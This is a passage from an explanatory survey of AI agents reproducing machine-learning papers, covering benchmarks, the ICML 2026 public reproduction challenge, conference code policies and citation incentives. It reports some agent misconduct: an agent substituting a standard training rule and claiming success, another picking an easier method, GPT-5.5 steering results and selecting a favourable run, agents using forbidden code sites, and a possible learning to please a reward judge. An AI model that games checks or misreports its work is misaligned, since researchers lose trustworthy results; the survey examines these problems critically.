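| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) |
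| All four | 31 of 136 (23%) | 29 of 132 (22%) | 13 of 132 (10%) |

On about two thirds of the Retrain papers, the two stronger agents ran the right experiment and got at least a partial result, usually a number outside the tolerance.

Compute did not limit the agents, which mostly stopped early, either because they believed they had finished or because they had given up. Failed attempts used 29% of their compute allowance on average, and all 400 attempts together used 1,888 of 10,208 hours. By contrast, twelve of the 22 attempts by Gundersen and colleagues' human reproducers ran out of time. At the prices the team assumed, each confirmed reproduction cost $66, including the cost of failed attempts.

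### Building on an unchecked copy

The most common mistake was implementing all or part of the method without checking any piece against the paper's numbers. It was the main cause of failure in 63 of the 400 attempts, 38 of them in the Reimplement tier.

In one example, MiniMax-M2.7 worked on a paper with a target accuracy of 65.9%. The paper also reports 61.4% for a simple baseline, but the agent's implementation of that baseline reached only 54.21%. This was before the agent added the new method, so the problem was in the data, the network, the training, or a detail that the paper leaves out. The agent noted the gap and continued, and its version of the full method reached 40.82%.

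Most papers already include such a check, because they print a baseline beside the new method. In the invented example, Joost gets 81% for the usual training method, exactly as published, so he knows that his data and training program are sound and that the missing three points have to do with the new method.

Successful agents that had to rebuild a component checked it against a reported number before devoting compute to it. Skipping this check became rarer with stronger agents, from 43 cases for the two weakest to 20 for the two strongest. But the team had a language model assign the causes after it had read the verdicts, and an unchecked component looks like the cause mainly when the result is wrong.

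Another 46 attempts failed because the agent ran a different experiment from the target's. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to compare ways of finding circuits inside a language model. Before writing any code, it chose the method it considered "the cleanest to implement" instead of the target's.

### Code, or different papers?

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop from 41% to 12% looks like the effect of missing code. To see whether chance could explain it, one divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, using the pooled rate p = 18/67 ≈ 0.27:

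z = (0.412 − 0.121) / √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/34 + 1/33)) ≈ 2.7

A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two tiers were equally hard. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the only agent for which the tiers differ reliably. The same calculation gives z = 1.1 for Muse Spark 1.2, 1.2 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 for MiniMax-M2.7, all well below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Run and Retrain don't differ significantly even for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (z = 1.2). All four agents did worst in the Reimplement tier, which is suggestive, but they attempted the same 33 papers and would all have done worse if those papers happened to be hard.

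The Reimplement papers may have been harder. Their target experiments need 19 H100-hours on average, compared with 4 in the Run tier, and scores fell as experiments needed more compute. But compute explains only a small part of the gap. The twelve papers that needed the most compute include eight from the Reimplement tier and none from the Run tier, and only one of the 48 attempts at them succeeded. Leaving out all twelve raises the combined Reimplement rate from 10% to 12% or 13%, still far below the 23% for Run. Authors who don't publish code may also write less complete papers, but nobody has measured that here.

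The agents' training may have widened the gap. All four models are newer than the papers and could have been trained on the released code, which would help them in the Run and Retrain tiers but not where no code exists. Each agent attempted each paper only once, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between attempts.

The team left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so the results don't show what the strongest agents can do. It also had no people attempt the same papers. In 76 attempts, the agent ran what looked like a faithful version of the experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Without human attempts to compare, the team can't say whether the agent made a subtle mistake, the result varies by chance, or the published number is wrong.

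### Stronger models without the authors' code

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked agents to reproduce 20 prominent ICML 2024 papers, nearly all of which have public code. Agents could use the web, but each paper had a list of forbidden sites that included the authors' code and other people's reproductions. A monitor caught 10 violations in 646 attempts, and the attempts with violations scored zero.

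The agent submits a program, and the benchmark runs it on a fresh machine so that results the agent merely typed in don't count. A language model then grades it against a list of requirements that the researchers wrote with one of the paper's authors. The 20 lists contain 8,316 requirements of three kinds: the code looks correct, it ran, and the result matches the paper's. The score is the weighted share of requirements that the program meets.

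This score differs from a reproduction rate. Suppose the list for the invented paper gave a weight of 2 to correct code for the new method, 1 to running it and 1 to confirming the improvement. Joost's program would score 75%, although its results contradict the paper's main claim.

In PaperBench's main experiment in 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts per paper. The model scores are now far out of date. Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it scored 93 on PaperBench, the highest in a comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team.

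The scores of 21 and 93 are comparable only if Alibaba used the full benchmark and not Code-Dev, a cheaper version in which the grader reads the code without running it. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same setup. Memorization could also explain some of the rise. Starace and colleagues warned that future models might have learned the papers' public code during training, and by 2026 that code had been online for about two years.

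PaperBench also gives the agent an addendum with clarifications from the authors, so it doesn't test the papers on their own. By Raff's definition, a paper that needs such an addendum is not independently reproducible. Liu and colleagues found that papers in the benchmark fully specify fewer than half of the requirements, so an agent's score may depend heavily on clarifications, good guesses or memory. Still, a model that scores 93 without looking up the authors' code has abilities that the 12% and 15% in *RECLAIM* don't reflect.

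Training can also improve a weak agent. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) started in August from Qwen3.6-27B, the model that reproduced two of the 33 Reimplement papers. Their company, Inherent, built 310 practice tasks called Replica from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate the figure. If the full experiment is too big, the agent has to design a faithful smaller one. The trained agent, Faraday, can hand the programming to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5, so Faraday mainly learns what to try and when to reject a result.

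Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of 68 new tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. Its average lead on the new tasks was 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. Its improvement over the untrained Qwen model was larger.

The language model that scored the attempts also supplied the reward during training, so Faraday may partly have learned what earns a high score from that judge. The judge agrees only weakly with people. When both ranked the same attempts, they put about 60% of pairs in the same order (a Kendall's τ of 0.19), compared with about 65% for two people and 50% for guessing. The researchers had picked tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably better. People preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases where the judge put it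 well ahead, but Falck and colleagues point out that this can't show whether people would prefer it on average.

Some of the differences they describe are about honesty more than skill. One task was to reproduce a 2002 figure in which a trained network generates precisely timed signals. When training failed at first, Faraday's coding assistant proposed setting the network's weights by hand. Faraday rejected this and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the right answer and then selected a favourable version. Both approaches can produce the right figure, but only Faraday's tests whether such a network can learn the task.

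Every agent did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contains less about these papers and that their experiments are harder to run at a smaller scale. If the first reason is right, an agent's success with a famous old paper is partly due to what others have since written about it.

### Learning about a paper from a failed attempt

How much an agent's failure reveals about a paper depends on how often the agent succeeds with papers that can be reproduced. Suppose that 63.5% of papers are independently reproducible, borrowing Raff's figure, and that an agent reproduces 12% of all papers and never succeeds by accident. The chance that a paper is reproducible even though the agent failed is

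(0.635 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.59

The failure lowers the estimated probability that the paper is reproducible only slightly, from 63.5% to 59%. An agent that succeeded with 90% of the reproducible papers would reproduce 57% of all papers, and its failure would lower the estimate to about 15%, which would be a good reason to look at the paper more closely.

The agents' success rates on reproducible papers in the Reimplement tier are unknown because nobody has established which of those papers are reproducible. *ReproBridge* avoided this problem for reruns by giving agents only results that people had already matched. Testing reimplementation requires a similar set, perhaps of papers that several people have reimplemented successfully without the authors' code.

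Even with a detailed log, it may be unclear whether the paper or the agent is at fault. Muse Spark 1.2 attempted a paper on training compressed networks for which the authors released no code. It implemented the paper's rule for updating the network, but after two passes through the training images the network classified only 11.8% of test images correctly, barely better than guessing among ten classes. A standard rule reached 83.3%. The agent switched to the standard rule, scored 89.26% against a target of 79.01%, and reported a success, which the grader disqualified.

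The agent's program multiplies the gradient by the learning rate twice, so with the usual small values each step would be tiny. The paper's formula may contain an error or omit a detail, the agent may have misread it, or the rule may need a much larger learning rate than usual. An expert could probably find out in an afternoon, but readers can't tell from the verdict "disqualified" whether the formula is correct.

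A success is stronger evidence than a failure, especially where there is no released code for the agent to have memorised. The 13 successes in the Reimplement tier cover between 5 and 13 of the 33 papers, depending on how much the agents overlapped. For those papers, the text and public data were enough for a program written from scratch to reach the target, within a tolerance that is sometimes wider than the claimed improvement. All four agents failed on at least 20 papers. The most useful failures would be those in which the agent matched the published baseline but missed the new method's result, because they narrow the problem to the new part of the paper. The team has released the transcripts, so anyone can look for such cases.

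## The public reproduction of ICML 2026 papers, and what conferences reward

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face and alphaXiv ran a challenge inviting anyone with an AI agent to reproduce papers from that year's ICML. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv builds tools for working with research papers. The challenge covered more than twenty times as many papers as *RECLAIM*, with much less control over who attempted what. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, counts 1,221 participants, who published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. ICML accepted 6,352 papers, according to Chen Shuyu's *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* (2026), so the participants attempted about 35% of them.

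The total of 35,908 claims probably counts a claim again each time another logbook tests it. That is 5.3 claims per logbook, which is typical of the two most active participants. If all the claims were different, the papers would average sixteen each.

### How an attempt worked

Each participant picked a paper and gave it to an agent with Hugging Face's guide, *Reproducing ICML 2026*. The agent was to use the authors' code if there was any, and otherwise attempt an independent reproduction. The challenge therefore mixed reruns with reimplementations, and Abid's totals don't separate them. The agent recorded its commands, outputs and costs in a public logbook, with a page for each claim.

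A language model, GLM-5.2, then judged each claim on the evidence in the logbook. Under Hugging Face's (2026) rules, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a "toy" test at reduced scale or scope earned one, and anything else earned none. Awarding equal points for reproduction and falsification was sensible, because it gave participants no reason to prefer either. But the guide set no numerical tolerance for a match, and the scoring rewarded people for testing as many claims as possible.

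| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different participants | 242 | 11% |

The rows overlap. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because something was missing from the released materials or the test was too small.

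### Two verdicts on one claim

The judge sometimes reached opposite verdicts on the same claim. In a reply to a post by ProCreations, the second-place participant, another user described rebuilding the leaderboard from its public files and finding 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. These claims came from 240 papers, close to Abid's 242.

One of them was a mathematical statement about a range of values of a setting α, up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 at 60 model widths and found that the statement failed. Another participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths, found that it held, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks. As the user put it, "the verdict field describes the logbook, not the paper". A statement about a whole range is false if it fails at one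 point, so the test at 2/3 disproves this one if the calculation is right, and the tests at the other four values could never have verified it.

ProCreations had 267 falsifications, and for 142 of them another participant's logbook had verified the identical claim. Such conflicts make the 23% hard to interpret, and so does the number of verdicts behind it. With about three logbooks per paper and five claims per logbook, an average paper received some sixteen verdicts. If every claim at the conference were true and the judge wrongly accepted a falsification 1.6% of the time, the share of papers with at least one falsified claim would be

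1 − 0.984¹⁶ ≈ 0.23

This assumes that the errors are independent and the logbooks evenly spread, and neither is likely. But it shows that a small error rate per claim can make a large share of papers appear faulty. The share of papers with at least one verified claim grows with the number of attempts in the same way.

People later reviewed some of the falsifications and found that a number were wrong, while others held up. Abid reports a flawed theorem about robustness in one paper and, in another, counterexamples that appear too late for short experiments to find. In a third, the code trained on a different loss function from the one in the theory. In a fourth, padding tokens, the filler added to make texts equally long, distorted the evaluation. A rerun that only compared final numbers would probably have missed all four problems. The organisers contacted authors, some of whom confirmed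 the findings and began corrections.

### Chosen papers and small budgets

The participant in first place published 363 logbooks, or 19 a day during the challenge, and earned full points on 1,930 of 1,941 claims. Only 171 of those claims were not verified, so at least 192 of the logbooks had every claim verified. The count of 266 fully reproduced papers may therefore depend heavily on the agents of one or two people. At 19 papers a day, it is also doubtful that anyone looked closely at the experiments.

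Some claims took very little work to test. ProCreations' *Falsification logbook* marks six claims in a paper on relational reasoning in language models as false after redoing arithmetic from the paper's own tables. One is a 45% drop in accuracy, which should be 35%. The recalculation took a few seconds and required no model queries. Such errors should be corrected, but finding them doesn't show whether anyone else can obtain the scores in the tables.

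A paper on running language models over long texts in segments is at the other extreme. To reproduce it, JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave a commercial model ten maths problems, with two tries each, and expected two points for toy-scale tests. The experiment could not have tested the paper's method, because the method changes how a model processes text and customers can't make that change to a commercial model.

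Limited funding was one reason the tests were small. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the first 750 participants to ask could get $20 of computing credit each, and the credits had run out by 17 July. The credits totaled $15,000, or about $2.20 per logbook, whereas each confirmed reproduction in *RECLAIM* cost $66. Participants could also spend their own money. They could save a lot if a paper relied on a commercial model that was not the subject of the research, because the rules let the agent substitute a similar open model and still earn full points.

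The 51% is therefore not an estimate for ICML as a whole. Participants had good reason to choose papers that took few resources to test, and these may well be easier to reproduce than the other 65%. Small budgets, on the other hand, lower the figure by leaving undecided some claims that a proper test would have confirmed. Repeated attempts were also not necessarily independent, because the logbooks were public and Hugging Face wanted the next agent to be able to read them. The logbooks are more useful individually, as leads that an author or an expert can check.

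### What NeurIPS asked for in 2019

Participants in the public reproduction of ICML 2026 papers competed for $4,000 of computing credit, and anyone with a verified logbook got a certificate (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). Researchers have usually had less to gain from reproducing other people's work, or from making their own easy to reproduce. NeurIPS tried to change this in 2019 with a programme that combined a checklist, a code policy and a reproducibility challenge (Pineau et al.).

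Authors had to fill in the checklist when they submitted a paper and again for the final version. They answered that the paper clearly described its method for 97% of submissions, and that error bars, which show the uncertainty of a result, did not apply for 36%. Authors were judging their own papers, and Liu and colleagues' check of later ICML papers gives reason to doubt their answers. Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the answers useful. Pineau and colleagues say that the accuracy of the answers is an open question and that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

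Under its code policy, NeurIPS expected, but did not require, code with accepted papers that tested a new algorithm. Some researchers objected that private data or company software would make releasing code impossible. Others objected that code can contain mistakes and that reimplementation from the paper is valuable, which is close to Raff's view. Pineau and colleagues agreed, but replied that code makes it much easier to check a result or reimplement a method.

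The share of accepted papers with code rose from less than 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. ICML, which strongly encouraged code that year, reached 67%. Not all of the increase was due to the policy, because code sharing was already becoming more common.

The reviewers' answers about code are also informative:

| Answer | Number |
|---|---|
| The authors provided code | 5,298 |
| The reviewer looked at it | 2,255 |
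| It was useful for the review | 1,315 |
| There was no code, and the reviewer wished there had been | 3,881 |

Fewer than half of the reviewers with access to a paper's code looked at it, yet papers submitted with code received higher scores. This fits Raff and Farris's moral-hazard argument, although authors with better papers may also be more willing to share code.

Volunteers, many of them students on university courses, signed up to reproduce 173 accepted papers for the challenge, and 84 of their reports went through review. Pineau and colleagues found that most reports were too nuanced to reduce to a single score.

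### How many papers release code now

Hicsonmez and colleagues used a stricter method to count papers with code at five conferences from 2021 to 2025. They had a language model pick the link most likely to lead to each paper's code, tried to copy the repository, and had the model check whether it held training or testing code. A dead link or an empty page therefore counts as no code. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. CVPR and ICCV are computer-vision conferences, and ICCV is held every other year, so its 2024 columns show 2023 figures.

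| Conference | Any code, 2021 | Any code, 2024 | Any code, 2025 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 39.1% | 46.2% | 44.1% | 43.2% | 38.7% |
| ICCV | 42.1% | 47.9% | 41.0% | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| ICLR | 47.7% | 52.2% | 51.3% | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| ICML | 31.3% | 43.7% | 44.5% | 40.2% | 39.4% |
| NeurIPS | 38.4% | 50.9% | 49.3% | 47.1% | 36.4% |

Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a marked decline in 2025 at all five conferences, but their own counts don't support this for code in general. The share of papers with code fell sharply only at ICCV, slipped by one or two points at CVPR, ICLR and NeurIPS, and rose slightly at ICML. They also report a decline at ICLR since 2023, but the share there has stayed between 51% and 52%. The share of papers with training code did fall at all five. Part of the fall at NeurIPS may come from the method, because 41% of the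 supposed code links there failed in 2025, up from 25% the year before.

Across the five conferences, the team found code for 8,432 of 18,029 papers from 2025 (47%) and trained models for a fifth. The share with code is far below the 74.4% that NeurIPS recorded in 2019. Some of the difference must come from dead links and from code that authors attached as a file instead of linking to it. The 47% is also well below the share in *RECLAIM*, where 77% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers with a verified answer had code and data. But that search gave no verified answer for 313 of its 1,000 papers. If none of those had code, the share would be about 53%, close to the 49.3% in the table.

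### Citations as a reward

Conferences may need fewer rules if releasing code or writing a reproducible paper brings more citations. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, examined whether they do, after Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had concluded that papers in psychology, economics and social science that fail to replicate are cited more.

Raff's main objection was statistical. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. In their data the mean is 438 citations and the variance 504,639, over a thousand times larger. Raff used a negative binomial model, which has an extra parameter φ for the spread:

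variance = μ + μ²/φ

He modelled citations year by year over a paper's first ten years, with an expected number for each year of

μ_t = exp(βr + b) × c^max(t − s, 0)

Here r is 1 if the paper was reproduced and 0 if not, and b sets the general level of citations in the field. The last factor lets citations grow or shrink by a factor c each year after a delay of s years. A positive β means reproduced papers are cited more.

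For the three fields in the original study, Raff found no relationship between reproducibility and citations. In medicine, reproduced papers had more citations. He then applied the model to his own set of 255 machine-learning papers, where both the papers he had reproduced and those with public code had higher citation rates.

That is encouraging, but the causation could run the other way. Some of the papers in Raff's study covered well-known methods, which were probably easier to reproduce, so a paper's popularity can make it more reproducible. The same caution applies to the higher citation counts that Hicsonmez and colleagues found for papers with code.

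### A place to publish reproductions

Citations go to the original paper, so a reproducer needs a different reward. The database conference SIGMOD had a repeatability track as early as 2008. Raff and Farris asked for such tracks in machine learning, and NeurIPS has one in 2026, having made the ML Reproducibility Challenge, the successor to the 2019 event, an official track.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites studies of work published since 2025, whether they confirm the original results or fail to reproduce them. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept each study, and the organisers then check only that it fits the track. Reproducers can present their work at NeurIPS, but it does not appear in the proceedings.

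The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, which their authors are due to present in Sydney on 10 December. By comparison, NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers to its main track in 2025. The 16 include two pairs in which both papers cover the same original paper, so a reader can compare independent attempts, as Breznau and colleagues recommend. The best-paper award went to a study that used AI agents to audit the code behind NeurIPS 2025 papers.

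One of the two outstanding-paper awards went to a critique of min-p, a way of choosing the next word when a language model generates text. The original min-p paper had the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025 and was among the few selected for a talk. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, recounts how a labmate spent three months trying to improve on min-p before noticing that almost any method could be made to look best if one didn't control for how much each had been tuned. Rerunning the original paper's code would not reveal this problem, because every method's numbers could match the published ones exactly.

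The position paper *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a venue for this kind of work. It argues that flawed papers waste the time of researchers who build on them, draw resources away from careful work and encourage others to be less careful, and that the damage is worst when a conference has given the paper a prize. Its examples include *Privacy for Free*, an ICML 2022 prize-winner about using condensed datasets to protect privacy, which other researchers publicly contested.

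The min-p critique shows that a refutation can already get a prominent place, which weakens the case for a separate track. But the NeurIPS track would not have taken a critique of *Privacy for Free*, which is too old. The track also requires reproducibility to be the central subject, and an error in a proof or an unfair comparison may have nothing to do with whether the results can be reproduced. Pineau and colleagues observe that refuting a published finding takes much more evidence than publishing one.

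A refutation can be wrong too, as the ICML challenge showed. Raff withheld the titles of the papers he tried to reproduce because of this risk. A track for refutations would need careful review and a right of reply, and both take time from reviewers who already have too many papers.

### Checking results without the code

Hicsonmez and colleagues accept that conferences will not force everyone to release code, since some authors have legal or commercial reasons to keep it private. Even when code is available, they think reviewers can't be expected to read a program that took months to write. They propose two lighter checks. Authors would submit the logs their training software recorded during the main experiments, and reviewers would compare them with the paper. Authors would also submit their model's outputs and the short program that scores them, and a reviewer would run it to check the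 published number.

The conference would publish the verdict on each check: consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable. Authors could ask for an exemption, for example if their data are private. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, checking a short scoring program took about five minutes, and checking a longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour. By the time the conference opens, a reviewer would also confirm that a promised code link leads to actual code, because repositories marked "code coming soon" often still carry that notice a year later.

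These checks would catch mistyped and made-up numbers, unless the authors forged the files as well. They would help less in a case like the invented paper's. The saved outputs already include the averaging over ten crops, so the scoring program would return 84% and the paper would pass. The training log might show 81% at the end of the run, and an attentive reviewer could then ask where the other three points came from. Hicsonmez and colleagues say that a consistent rating would not certify a paper as reproducible.
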